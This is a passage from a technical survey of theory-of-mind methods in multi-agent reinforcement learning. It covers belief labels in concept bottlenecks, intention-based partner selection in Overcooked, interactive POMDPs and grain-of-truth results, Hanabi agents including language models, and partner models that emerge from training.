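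The researchers chose five kinds of label: whether an opponent is within range, which script the attackers are following, which opponent to pursue, and the angle and distance to each opponent. Only the script label describes the other agents' intentions. One version of the policy had all five kinds and no residual, a second had the first three and a residual, and a third had no labels. The table shows the defenders' win rates. The rates in brackets are those achieved when an algorithm corrected every wrong label at every step.

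| Game | All labels, no residual | Some labels and a residual | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2 | 0.83 (0.84) | 0.51 (0.55) | 0.19 |
| 3 against 3 | 0.74 (0.80) | 0.55 (0.57) | 0.16 |
| 5 against 5 | 0.78 (0.86) | 0.32 (0.40) | 0.31 |
| 2 against 2, real robots | 0.25 (0.95) | 0.10 (0.00) | 0.35 |

Labels made training more reliable as well as more successful. In the two smaller games, some runs with a residual did about as well as the fully labelled policy, but others did much worse. The policy without labels got stuck driving in circles and tagging constantly, a strategy that happened to work fairly well on real robots.

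Most of this benefit came from the angle and distance labels rather than from modelling minds. When Zabounidis and colleagues trained without the script label, the win rate fell only from 0.83 to 0.80 with two robots per side and from 0.74 to 0.69 with three. When they trained without the angles and distances, it fell to 0.23 and 0.27. The observations already contained every robot's position and orientation, so these labels mainly taught the network to extract geometry that it had not learned to extract from reward.

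The intention label mattered more on the real robots, where the policy identified the attackers' script wrongly 53% of the time. Correcting all the labels raised the win rate from 0.25 to 0.95, while correcting all except the script raised it only to 0.60. The increase to 0.95 was the only statistically significant gain from correction, and it comes from 20 episodes. It also required an algorithm to supply the true values at every step, faster than a human supervisor could.

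Correction did not help the policy with a residual. Its angles and distances were unlabelled, so nobody could correct them. The researchers also suspect that the residual carried errors caused by the move from simulation to real robots. This is a practical reason to avoid residuals when an engineer can list enough labels.

### When the label set is incomplete

Often no such list exists. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023), from the same research group, studies that case with images, where it is easier to control what the labels leave out. The images belong to 100 classes in 20 groups of five, and the only label is the group. A correct label alone therefore allows 20% accuracy, and the residual has to supply the information that distinguishes the five classes in a group. The table shows each model's accuracy with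 the labels it predicted, with correct labels, and with labels taken from a random image.

| Model | Predicted labels | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 11% | 20% | 1% |
| Residual, no penalty | 60% | 72% | 59% |
| Residual, whitened | 60% | 68% | 59% |
| Residual, mutual-information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% |

Without a penalty, replacing the labels with random ones lowered the model's accuracy by only one percentage point, so its output barely depended on them. Whitening, the method used in the tag game, removes linear correlation between the labels and the residual, but it did not change this result. The mutual-information penalty made the model depend on its labels without lowering its ordinary accuracy. This is the best evidence for using the penalty in the belief method, although it comes from image recognition rather than a policy.

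The penalty can reduce accuracy when the labels are poor. On bird photographs with noisy labels, accuracy fell from 76% to 73% because the penalty keeps the residual from storing information that the labels convey badly. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, later found across five datasets that the penalty restored reliance on the labels without reducing predictive performance.

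Even without the residual, the labelled values themselves can carry unintended information that the model exploits. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that correcting a labelled value can then make the output worse, because the correction erases the extra information. A belief layer trained only on true values has less opportunity to learn to encode this extra information than one also trained on reward.

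### Larger games, and concepts without labels

Recent work has applied concept bottlenecks to larger multi-agent games, mostly without labels. The method in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ge, Zhu and Chen, 2025) uses 16 concepts and outperformed several standard methods in StarCraft battles and foraging. But its stated training loss includes only the task error, so the concepts need not match meanings that people chose. The concepts are also in the mixing network, which combines the agents' value estimates during training. Each agent acts on its own estimate, so it doesn't use the concepts when choosing actions.

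In *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), each agent summarises its history in a fixed number of concepts and calculates the value of every action from them. Training encourages the concepts to retain enough information to reconstruct the agent's observation, and the researchers then name each concept after checking which part of the observation it affects most. On one of the hardest StarCraft maps, agents using the full method won more than 90% of battles, but performance dropped sharply with only eight concepts.

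These results suggest that a wide enough bottleneck need not reduce performance in a complex game, but they provide little evidence about labelled beliefs. In one run, Sun and colleagues' concept 9 corresponded to a particular enemy unit, which is a fact about the battlefield rather than about what another agent believes. The same number may correspond to something else in another run. An engineer who needs a variable for "the partner thinks the pot is empty" can't count on getting one from a bottleneck.

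Someone who writes the list of concepts by hand has to decide which ones to include, and how often a concept is active is a poor guide to its importance. In *Prism* (2026), an agent that plays the board game Go through a concept bottleneck won every game against the program GnuGo. When the researchers replaced its moves with random ones wherever a certain concept was active, which was in 15.4% of positions, its win rate fell to 51.8%. Doing the same for the most common concept, active in 33.0% of positions, lowered its win rate by only 9.4 percentage points. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, calls for more studies with human users to find out whether the labels help the people who read them.

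### Beliefs trained towards the truth

False beliefs are rare but important, and the usual labels do not target them. Oguntola and colleagues train every first-order belief towards the facts. If the pot is full, training penalises the partner's belief layer for any other answer, even if the partner last saw the pot empty. The layer can still be wrong, because it predicts from what the partner has observed, but false beliefs arise only as prediction errors, which the second-order estimate is then supposed to predict.

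High overall accuracy doesn't show that the estimates track the partner's beliefs, because when those beliefs are true, estimates based only on the actual state of the world are also correct. Sally's belief has to be false in the Sally-Anne test for children for the same reason. An engineer has to score the estimates separately on the episodes in which the partner is mistaken.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) made this check possible by labelling false beliefs directly. Its model predicts which of 24 destinations a simulated pedestrian has chosen. All the destinations are open, but the pedestrian may believe that up to five are closed. The model first estimates the pedestrian's preferences, and whether the pedestrian believes each destination is open, from past walks alone. It then predicts the destination from these estimates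 and an unlabelled summary of the current walk.

The belief estimates were right for 76.1% of destinations, whereas a model that always predicted "open" would be right for at least 79%. On the destinations that pedestrians wrongly believed to be closed, the model's F1 score was 33.3%. This score combines the share of those destinations that the model found with the share of its "closed" predictions that were correct. Always predicting "open" would score zero, so the model had learned a little about false beliefs.

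The score had peaked at 40.4% earlier in training. Doering and colleagues explain that the belief layer lost some sensitivity to false beliefs as training concentrated on predicting destinations. Oguntola and colleagues' gradient block is meant to prevent this kind of drift.

The experiment also separates the effect of having labels from the effect of making predictions depend on them. When tested on combinations of false beliefs that were absent from training, with the whole walk visible, a model without labels identified 41% of the destinations. Adding the labels as an auxiliary loss raised this to 44%, and making the prediction depend on them raised it to 52%. Nearly all of that benefit seems to come from the preferences, because a version without the belief estimates came within one percentage point of the full model in the standard tests. Although the full model uses the belief estimates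 to compute its prediction, changing the belief about a pedestrian's actual destination to "closed" halfway through the walk lowered the predicted probability of that destination by only about 1.5 percentage points, or 2.4 for pedestrians who were not in the training data.

Outside simulation, nobody can supply such labels directly. Doering and colleagues suggest looking for behaviour that reveals a belief, such as travellers changing their route only after a public announcement that a line is closed. Before the announcement, a traveller heading for the closed line probably believes it is running. A partner in a kitchen could provide similar evidence by reaching for an onion, looking into the pot and putting the onion back.

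## Choosing actions from the model, including beliefs about beliefs

A cook that sees its partner put the onion back has learned something about the partner's beliefs, but it still has to choose its own next move. The easiest way is to pick from responses the designer prepared in advance. A more careful agent weighs all the possibilities at once, and sometimes it also has to consider what the partner believes about the agent itself.

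### Picking a prepared response

Engineers often prepare an agent to work with unfamiliar partners by training one policy with a large pool of simulated partners. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues argue that such a policy tends to learn behaviour that works passably with every partner without adapting to any of them. Their method, Theory-of-Mind-based Best Response Selection (TBS), trains several specialist policies and chooses among them during play.

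Ni and colleagues first trained a pool of ten Overcooked teams in self-play. They gave the agents small random rewards for events such as picking up a plate, so the teams developed different habits. They then swapped members between teams and computed a similarity score for each two teams A and B:

s(A, B) = [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ] / [ J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂) ].

Here J is the average score of two cooks playing together, and A₁ and A₂ are the members of team A. If the teams score 200 and 180 on their own, and 90 and 100 with a member swapped, their similarity is 190/380 = 0.5. A clustering algorithm groups similar teams and decides how many groups to make, which was three in one layout. This measure of similarity is sensible because it puts partners that suit the same teammate together, even if they move differently. TBS then trains one best-response policy for each group.

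To choose among these policies, TBS uses recurrent networks that predict the partner's intentions from what the modelling agent has observed. One predictor learns from all the clusters and the others from one cluster each. Every predictor outputs a probability for each of 44 labelled intentions, such as picking up an onion from a particular pile. At each step, the program computes a distance for every cluster c:

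D_c = Σₜ Σⱼ KL( p_c,t(j) ‖ p_all,t(j) ).

The sum runs over the steps so far and the intentions j. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The specialist for the cluster with the smallest distance then acts. Suppose the general predictor gives "fetch an onion" a probability of 0.8, while the predictors for two clusters give it 0.7 and 0.2. That intention adds 0.03 to the first cluster's distance and 0.83 to the second's.

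This rule never compares predictions with the partner's later actions. It works only if the general predictor has learned to recognise kinds of partner from the history, which it does in an unlabelled hidden state. An engineer can read the predicted intentions, but the step that identifies the partner is largely emergent.

Ni and colleagues tested TBS on seven Overcooked layouts with ten partners it had not been trained with. It matched or beat a single best-response policy on six of the layouts when the cooks could see everything, and on all seven when the view was restricted. Its average score was the highest of any method except an oracle that used the partner's own training teammate. Removing either the clustering or the selection step lowered the average.

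The advantage of TBS grew with the size of the pool. On Counter Circuit, the hardest layout, both methods improved as the pool grew from 5 to 75, but TBS improved more. The gap also widened in a signalling game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and presses one of four buttons, and Bob has to guess the number. Bob learns the right answer after each of the 16 rounds, so he can work out Alice's code. A single policy did about as well as TBS with a small pool of Alices, but did worse with a large one.

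It is less clear that the intention labels are responsible. One of the baselines, CBPR, also has specialist policies, but it chooses among them by using Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the partner. The researchers counted how often each method chose the action that the partner's own training teammate would have chosen. On this measure, TBS did better than every baseline except CBPR. TBS still had a higher average score than CBPR, so the agreement count is an imperfect guide to performance. But much of the benefit may come simply from having specialist policies.

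Ni and colleagues found similar evidence when they replaced the 44 intentions with 11 that ignored location, then with 6 even coarser ones, and finally with the 6 raw actions, such as stepping left. Average scores were similar, though finer intentions did slightly better than coarse ones and raw actions did slightly worse than intentions. On this evidence, the main reason to predict named intentions is that people can read them.

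TBS was fairly insensitive to the number of clusters, but it did worse when it considered only recent steps or reconsidered its choice less often. The long memory helps because the test partners never changed their strategy. The training labels also miss changes of mind. Each moment is labeled with the next thing the partner did with an object, so, as with Petran and Edelkamp's labels, the data doesn't show whether the partner first intended something else. The extra training takes modest compute, with one to two GPU-hours for each specialist and one to three for the predictors for one layout.

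### Weighing the possibilities

An agent that answers only its best guess discards its uncertainty, like the cook that kept acting on an 80% guess when delivering the finished soup would have earned more. The remedy is to give each action its average value under the current belief b,

Q̄(a) = Σ_θ b(θ) Q(a, θ),

where θ is the unknown fact about the partner and Q(a, θ) is the return of action a if θ is true. A cook that chose by these averages would have delivered the soup.

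In *Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems*, Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2021) built agents that act this way when each player has a private goal. The agents update b by Bayes' rule, using a learned model of the partner's policy. However, if the program computes each Q(a, θ) as though the agent will know θ from then on, the average leaves out the value of learning θ, for example by waiting a moment to see which way the partner turns.

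Yuan and colleagues dealt with the reverse problem of letting the partner know what the modelling agent wants. They gave Q another input, an estimate of what the partner currently believes about the modelling agent's goal. If two moves advance the task equally, the one that makes the goal obvious now has the higher value. The estimate is a second-order belief, and the agents model nothing deeper.

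In a kitchen game and an appointment-scheduling game, these agents performed nearly as well as the best methods, some of which relied on shared components. When agents from separately trained groups were mixed, this method performed best by a large margin. However, training required partners to reveal their goals and a simplified version of their beliefs after each game.

### Modelling a partner that is modelling you

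The interactive POMDP is the general framework for nested beliefs. An ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) treats other agents as noise in the environment, so an agent planning with one cannot learn what they are like. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) adds a model of the other agent to the state. Agent i keeps a probability distribution over pairs (s, mⱼ), where s is the physical state and mⱼ is a model of agent j. The model can be a simple rule, such as acting at random, or a complete description of a rational agent with its own reward function and beliefs, including beliefs about agent i.

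After acting and observing oᵢ, agent i updates its belief as follows:

b′(s′, mⱼ′) ∝ Σ b(s, mⱼ) P(aⱼ | mⱼ) T(s′ | s, a) Zᵢ(oᵢ | s′, a) Zⱼ(oⱼ | s′, a) [mⱼ′ = update(mⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ)].

The sum runs over the earlier states and models and over j's possible actions and observations. The final bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Agent i predicts what j did and what j would then have seen, and updates its model of j's beliefs accordingly. The cook needs this update to track the beliefs of a partner who missed the last onion.

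Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi avoid an infinite hierarchy by numbering the levels up from 0. In a simple kitchen version, a level-0 cook ignores its partner and fetches a plate if it thinks the pot is full, or an onion if it doesn't. A level-1 cook assumes that its partner is at level 0, predicts what it will fetch, and fetches the other item. A level-2 cook allows for a partner at either level 0 or level 1.

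Suppose the partner put in the last onion while the modelling agent was facing away, and the modelling agent then glanced into the pot. Both agents now know the pot is full. As before, the team earns 10 if the cooks fetch different items and 4 if they fetch the same one. A level-0 partner will fetch a plate. A level-1 partner's choice depends on whether it noticed the glance. If it did, it expects the modelling agent to fetch the plate, so it gets an onion for the next soup. If it didn't, it thinks the modelling agent is still going for an onion, so it fetches the plate itself. The table uses a 90% chance that the partner noticed.

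| Partner | What the partner fetches | Reward if the modelling agent fetches an onion | Reward if it fetches a plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Plate | 10 | 4 |
| Level 1 | Onion (0.9) or plate (0.1) | 4.6 | 9.4 |

A level-1 modelling agent always fetches an onion here, which is right if its partner is at level 0 but wrong if its partner is at level 1. An agent that is certain its partner is at level 1 fetches the plate, which is wrong if the partner is actually at level 0. A level-2 agent can assign a probability to each level, and it should fetch the plate only if the probability that its partner is at level 1 is above 56%. Deeper reasoning therefore helps only to the extent that the partner also reasons deeply.

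The computation required rises steeply with the depth of nested beliefs. If an agent considers at most M models at each level, solving a problem at level l takes on the order of Mˡ ordinary planning problems. With ten models per level, that means 10 problems at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3, each already hard to solve. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the work by representing beliefs with random samples. This concentrates computation on likely possibilities, but every sample at one level needs its own set of samples at the level below, so the total still grows exponentially.

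### When the other agent is as complex as the modeller

A finite hierarchy also leaves an agent unable to model opponents at its own level. A level-2 agent gives a level-2 opponent zero probability, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability that starts at zero. Adding levels only moves the problem to a higher level, because the best response to a set of models is usually more complex than any model in the set. Two agents designed in the same way would then each be missing from the other's set.

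An agent's prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives some probability to the other agents' actual policies. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that if every player's prior meets this condition and every player responds optimally to its beliefs, repeated play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

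*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player considers only policies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any belief about these policies is also in this set. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, means that the best response may fall outside the set.

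Their solution uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even when the program itself consults the oracle. A program could ask which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produce the other, contradicting the oracle. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random, which makes the two outputs equally likely. With such an oracle, Leike and colleagues constructed a set that contains every computable policy and the best responses.

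Even a grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play when the environment is unknown, because an agent may avoid an action it wrongly believes to be disastrous and never discover the mistake. Leike and colleagues (2016) showed that agents explore enough if they use Thompson sampling, drawing one hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting on it for a while. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a full solution for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, which the 2016 paper had not correctly proved. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that also predict their own actions. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose, so two identical copies may cooperate in a single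 round of the prisoner's dilemma.

These results prove that agents can model one another consistently without a limit on depth, but they are far from a practical engineering method. All the players must share the same oracle, and a real program can only approximate it. The approximate answers eventually become accurate, but there is no way to tell when they have.

In practice, designers limit how many levels of beliefs about beliefs an agent models. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) has a level-0 agent assume that others move at random, and a level-k agent assume that others reason only at lower levels. It predicts their actions with little compute by assuming that the environment is fully observable, so it can't predict what a partner with a false belief about the pot will do.

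*A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* also limits each agent to reasoning about lower levels, but it learns how deeply the others reason. It assumes that their levels follow a Poisson distribution with an unknown mean λ, and it describes its uncertainty about λ with a gamma distribution, whose parameters are a and b. After m rounds in which the opponent played at levels k₁, …, kₘ, the new estimate is

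λ′ = (a + k₁ + … + kₘ) / (b + m).

With a = b = 2, the estimate starts at 1. If the opponent then plays at levels 2, 2 and 1, the estimate rises to 7/5 = 1.4. The agent best responds to the resulting mixture of lower levels by averaging action values, which has the weakness described earlier. The update also assumes that the agent can tell which level produced each move, although two levels will often choose the same move. And because every policy in the framework depends on the true state of the environment, the framework, like *Interactive POMDP Lite*, cannot model false beliefs about that state.

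A designer can at least include a random-action model among the hypotheses, so that an unexpected move never rules out all of them. The agent still won't predict a sophisticated opponent well.

### Avoiding the regress in Hanabi

Much of the research on beliefs about beliefs uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5, and the team scores a point for each card it plays in the right order, up to 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. They can spend one of a few shared tokens to tell a teammate which of its cards have a certain colour or number. Good players infer more than a hint's literal content by considering why their teammate chose it, and they choose their own hints expecting teammates to do the same.

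In *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2021) gave agents nested beliefs. Each agent received a calculated probability for every card it might be holding, and an estimate of the same probabilities from its teammate's point of view. That estimate depends on what the teammate can see, including the agent's own hidden hand. Averaging over every possible hand was too slow, so they used the most likely one. The nested beliefs alone didn't improve on a standard learning algorithm. Scores rose only when the researchers also rewarded hints that brought the teammate's estimated beliefs closer to the truth, and the gain with five players was about two points. Oguntola and colleagues later used second-order beliefs as a reward in a similar way.

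The Bayesian Action Decoder, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2019, avoids nesting by using a public belief, a probability distribution over everyone's hidden cards that depends only on what all the players know. Every player can compute it and knows that the others can too, so no player needs to model a teammate's version of it. Before each turn, the players use the public belief to work out the same rule, which maps each hand the acting player might see to an action. When that player acts, everyone eliminates the hands for which the rule would have produced a different action.

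In the kitchen, the shared rule might be "step left if you saw the pot full and right if you saw it empty". If the public belief gives each case a probability of 0.5 and the partner steps left, everyone then assigns a probability of 1 to the pot being full. Yuan and colleagues describe the method as a single "super-agent" that controls all the players. They found that it worked well when there were at least as many actions as private facts to signal. It worked worse when there were fewer actions, because one action then had to stand for several facts.

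The public belief is explicit, readable and consistent across the team. But the code is arbitrary, so a stranger might step left because the plates are there, and the team would confidently draw a possibly false conclusion about the pot. The method therefore suits a team that one engineer controls completely.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues designed off-belief learning, published in 2021, to stop such codes from forming. During training, the agent interprets its partner's past moves as if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen them, but it assumes that both players will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. It values an action after history h as

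Q(a | h) = E[ reward + future return under π₁ ], with the hidden state drawn from P(state | h, π₀).

If π₀ acts at random, the partner's choice of move carries no information about what it knows, so a hint that a card is red means only that the card is red. The agent learns to give hints that are useful when read literally, and to play a card when the facts support it. The designer can then use the learned policy, π₁, as the fixed policy in another round of training, so that the next agent learns what a partner's moves imply when the partner behaves this way.

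Suppose again that the partner steps to the left, and that the plates are on that side. Under a random policy, the step is equally likely whether or not the partner saw a full pot, so an estimated probability of 0.5 that it did stays at 0.5. If the first-round policy would step left with probability 0.9 after seeing a full pot and 0.3 otherwise, the second-round agent raises its estimate to 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. The inference now rests on a practical reason for going left, which a stranger might share. Separate training runs should also arrive at similar policies, because they all start from the same random one.

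This resembles the levels of an interactive POMDP, but the agent doesn't estimate its actual partner's level or hold a list of partner types. The explicit beliefs are used for training, and the finished agent can be an ordinary recurrent policy with no labelled beliefs to inspect. Off-belief learning also can't develop a code where only an arbitrary one would help, as in the Test-Time kitchens of OvercookedV2. If signals carry no information in the first round, the agent has no reason to send any, so the agent trained in the next round has none to interpret.

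### Where Hanabi play stands now

Hanabi is close to solved for agents that play with copies of themselves. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar et al., 2026) reports that the Bayesian Action Decoder and off-belief learning both reached about 24 points in two-player games. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond et al., 2025) reports an average of 24.61 for SPARTA, which adds search during play. Some shuffles of the deck make a perfect score impossible, so there is little room left to improve.

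How to build agents that play well with people is much less settled. Dizdarević and colleagues built artificial stand-ins for human players from more than 100,000 two-player games and about 46,500 three-player games on a popular website. They first trained networks to imitate the players, then improved the networks by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from human play. Researchers can test an agent in 1,000 games with these stand-ins, which stay on a private server so that nobody can train against them. The first agents tested included one trained with off-belief learning and one based on the language model DeepSeek-R1. Dizdarević and colleagues concluded that current methods had significant difficulty playing in a way that suits people.

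The stand-ins are themselves biased, because everyone in the data followed versions of one published set of conventions. An agent that scores badly with them may play sensibly but not know those conventions.

Language models learn many human conventions from their training text, but they have played less well. Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 models, each in teams of two to five copies of itself.

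| Players | Typical score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Best language models tested | 15–18 |
| R3D2, a specialised agent trained on text descriptions of the game | 20 or more with two to four players, about 18 with five |
| Experienced people | About 18–23 |

The first row is probably out of date, because the language models tested, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. The row also uses more lenient scoring than Dizdarević and colleagues do. A team that made too many mistakes kept the points it had already scored, but it would get zero under their rules.

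The same experiments give some evidence that supplying beliefs explicitly helps. In one condition, the game software listed the colours and numbers that each hidden card could still have, from its holder's point of view. In another, the models had to work this out for themselves and carry their notes from turn to turn. The four strongest models all did worse when keeping their own notes. Average scores fell by about 1.2 points for o3 and 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

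Giving a model the beliefs did not ensure that it used them. In a smaller test with Grok-3-mini, removing the list of possibilities from an existing prompt raised the average score from 14.5 to 15.4. A prompt that included the list and told the model to calculate a probability for each card before choosing a move averaged 16.1. These averages come from ten runs of a single deal, so the differences may be partly chance.

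Mixing language models in a team did not cause the collapse in scores that often occurs when independently trained reinforcement learning agents play together. Teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 and teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 when the models kept their own notes, and teams with one Grok-3-mini among o4-mini players scored in between. Ramesh and colleagues tried only this pair of models and call the evidence preliminary.

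## Letting a model of others emerge from training

An engineer can leave the choice of labels, prediction targets and levels of nesting to training. The usual method is to give the policy a memory, train it with many different partners, and reward it only for its performance on the task.

### Why reward should favour remembering the partner

Suppose every episode brings a new partner that is quick with either onions or plates, with equal probability, and the modelling agent can tell it which job to do. The team makes 10 soups if the partner spends the episode on its quick job and 4 if it spends it on the other. A policy that always assigns the same job averages 7 soups. A policy that assigns a job, watches for the first tenth of the episode and then gives the partner its better job averages 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.7. To make the extra 2.7 soups, the agent has to remember how the partner performed,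 because the kitchen may later look the same with either partner. Since remembering raises the reward, training should favour a hidden state that keeps this evidence.

In general, the best action after a history h depends on P(z | h), the probability of each partner type z given what has happened so far. Histories that call for different actions must therefore lead to different hidden states, but training does not reward the agent for distinguishing histories that call for the same action. The model that emerges should cover only what affects the agent's choices. This argument shows which distinctions would increase reward, but experiments are needed to test whether the agent learns them in training.

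### Partners that work at different speeds

Mon-Williams and colleagues ran this experiment in Overcooked. Their modelling agent was a recurrent network with a hidden state of 128 numbers. Each partner had a fixed skill level at each of two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup, set by how many steps it had to wait between actions. The researchers drew the two waiting times independently from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 steps in training and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 in testing, so most test combinations were new. The modelling agent always waited two steps, and could use an extra action to set the partner's job. It earned reward for delivering soup, plus a temporary bonus early in training for filling the pot and cooking, but no reward concerning the partner.

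Three comparison agents each lacked one part of this arrangement.

| Agent | Memory | Varied partners | Sets the partner's job | How well probes read the partner's speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Best |
| Single partner | Yes | No | Yes | Less well |
| No influence | Yes | Yes | No | Worst |
| Memoryless | No | Yes | Yes | No memory to read |

Across five kitchen layouts, the full-recipe agent earned more reward than the memoryless and single-partner agents. It also matched partners to their faster job more consistently. At the start of an episode, linear probes trained to read the partner's speed at each job from the hidden state did no better than probes trained on random numbers. The hidden-state probes became more accurate over the episode for all three recurrent agents, with the largest gain for the full-recipe agent.

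The agent without influence had trained with the whole range of partners, yet its memory held less information about their speeds than that of an agent that had only ever met one. This fits the argument from reward, since an agent that can't reassign its partner gains little from knowing what the partner is good at. But some of the gap may come from agents remembering their own assignments. If an agent usually gives its partner the job the partner does faster, a probe could infer the partner's speeds from the agent's memory of which job it assigned. The agent without influence had no such decision to remember.

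The effect also depended on how fast the modelling agent itself was. When Mon-Williams and colleagues made it faster, it settled on a policy that ignored the partner's properties, and when they made it slower, it struggled to learn an effective policy. They trained five runs for each layout and kept the one with the highest return, so the results show what the training method can produce but are weaker evidence of how reliably it does so.

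In a second experiment, the researchers changed the agent's partner halfway through 600-step test episodes, replacing one that was fast at preparing ingredients with one that was fast at serving. In all three layouts tested, soup production recovered after the change, and the agent moved its partner from mostly preparing to mostly serving. The agent's hidden states also moved towards those it had in episodes spent entirely with the second kind of partner. The agent had practised for this, because half of its training episodes could include a change of partner at an unpredictable moment.

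In the third experiment, the agent was blind, observing only its own position, the direction it faced and what it was holding. Its partner only prepared ingredients, and the researchers varied how often the partner acted at random. Blind recurrent agents trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with a single partner and 1.08 for memoryless agents.

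Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind agents modelled their partners, but for this experiment they report only soup production, with no probe results. A blind agent needs memory just to count the onions in the pot, so the memoryless agent's low score is weak evidence of partner modelling. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is better evidence, although some of it could come from learning to cope with unreliable help in general, without telling one partner from another.

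The model that emerged in the first two experiments could hardly have represented the partners' beliefs as well as their competence, because the partners were networks without memory. Such a partner cannot keep believing that the pot is empty after it has looked away, so the partners had no false beliefs to model during training. Testing this method on the false-belief kitchen would require training with partners that miss events and remember what they last saw, in situations where the best action depends on what they missed.

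### From adapting to extorting to cooperating

The same approach can have surprising effects when the other agents are also learning and their interests conflict. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues studied a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each earns 1, and if both defect, each earns 0. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1. Independent learners usually end up defecting.

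Each learning agent played half of its episodes against another learning agent. In the other half it faced a simple opponent with five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it had.

The researchers trained recurrent networks of the same size with two methods. One, A2C, learns from reward alone. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement, trains the network to predict the coming actions, observations and rewards, then uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours moves that lead to higher returns. In this game, an observation reveals the opponent's last move, so that network is directly trained to predict opponents. Only the A2C agents are therefore a clear example of a model of others emerging without direct training. Agents of both kinds learned to cooperate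 with each other.

Weis and colleagues then took the process apart:

1. They trained an agent only against the simple opponents. It learned to work out its opponent's strategy during the episode and to play the best response.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, a strategy that makes cooperating worthwhile for the victim while keeping most of the gains.
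3. They trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative, first within episodes and then, as training continued, from the start.

Extortion works because the victim adapts. Suppose the extorter always defects after the victim defects, and cooperates 70% of the time after the victim cooperates. Cooperating lowers the victim's payoff by 1 in the current round, whatever the extorter does. But it raises the chance that the extorter cooperates in the next round from 0 to 0.7, which adds 1.4 to the victim's expected payoff. A victim that learns this will always cooperate, and will earn 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per round while the extorter earns 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. An opponent that always defected could not be extorted. Others can therefore exploit an agent's ability to infer what they are doing and adapt to it.

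The third step was less reliable for the agents trained on reward alone. A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they fell back into mutual defection.

When Weis and colleagues removed the simple opponents from the pool, the agents learned to defect. They also defected when the researchers kept the mixed pool but told each agent at the start of the episode whom it was facing. These informed agents received a simple opponent's exact probabilities, or a row of zeros if the opponent was another learner. An agent with this information doesn't need to adapt to its opponent's behaviour during play, so an extorter has nothing to exploit. The zeros also let it keep a separate policy for learners, unaffected by what it had learned from the simple opponents. Because the informed agents did not infer anything, their defection doesn't show that agents must infer identity implicitly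 to cooperate, and so it isn't evidence against explicit models.

An agent with an explicit model would normally start out not knowing what type of opponent it faces. It might keep a labelled probability for each type, update it after every move and act on the result. Such an agent would still adapt during the episode, so an opponent could still shape its behaviour, and cooperation might emerge in the same way. Weis and colleagues did not test an agent of this kind.

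### Does attention update beliefs about opponents?

Neither experiment explains how a network turns a history of moves into an estimate of who made them. A 2026 position paper, *Attention as Natural Gradient*, proposes an answer for transformers, the networks behind modern language models. A transformer's attention layers assign weights to the earlier items in a sequence and use them to combine the items. According to the paper, each attention layer can be seen as a step of belief updating, with the weights serving as the probabilities of different opponent types.

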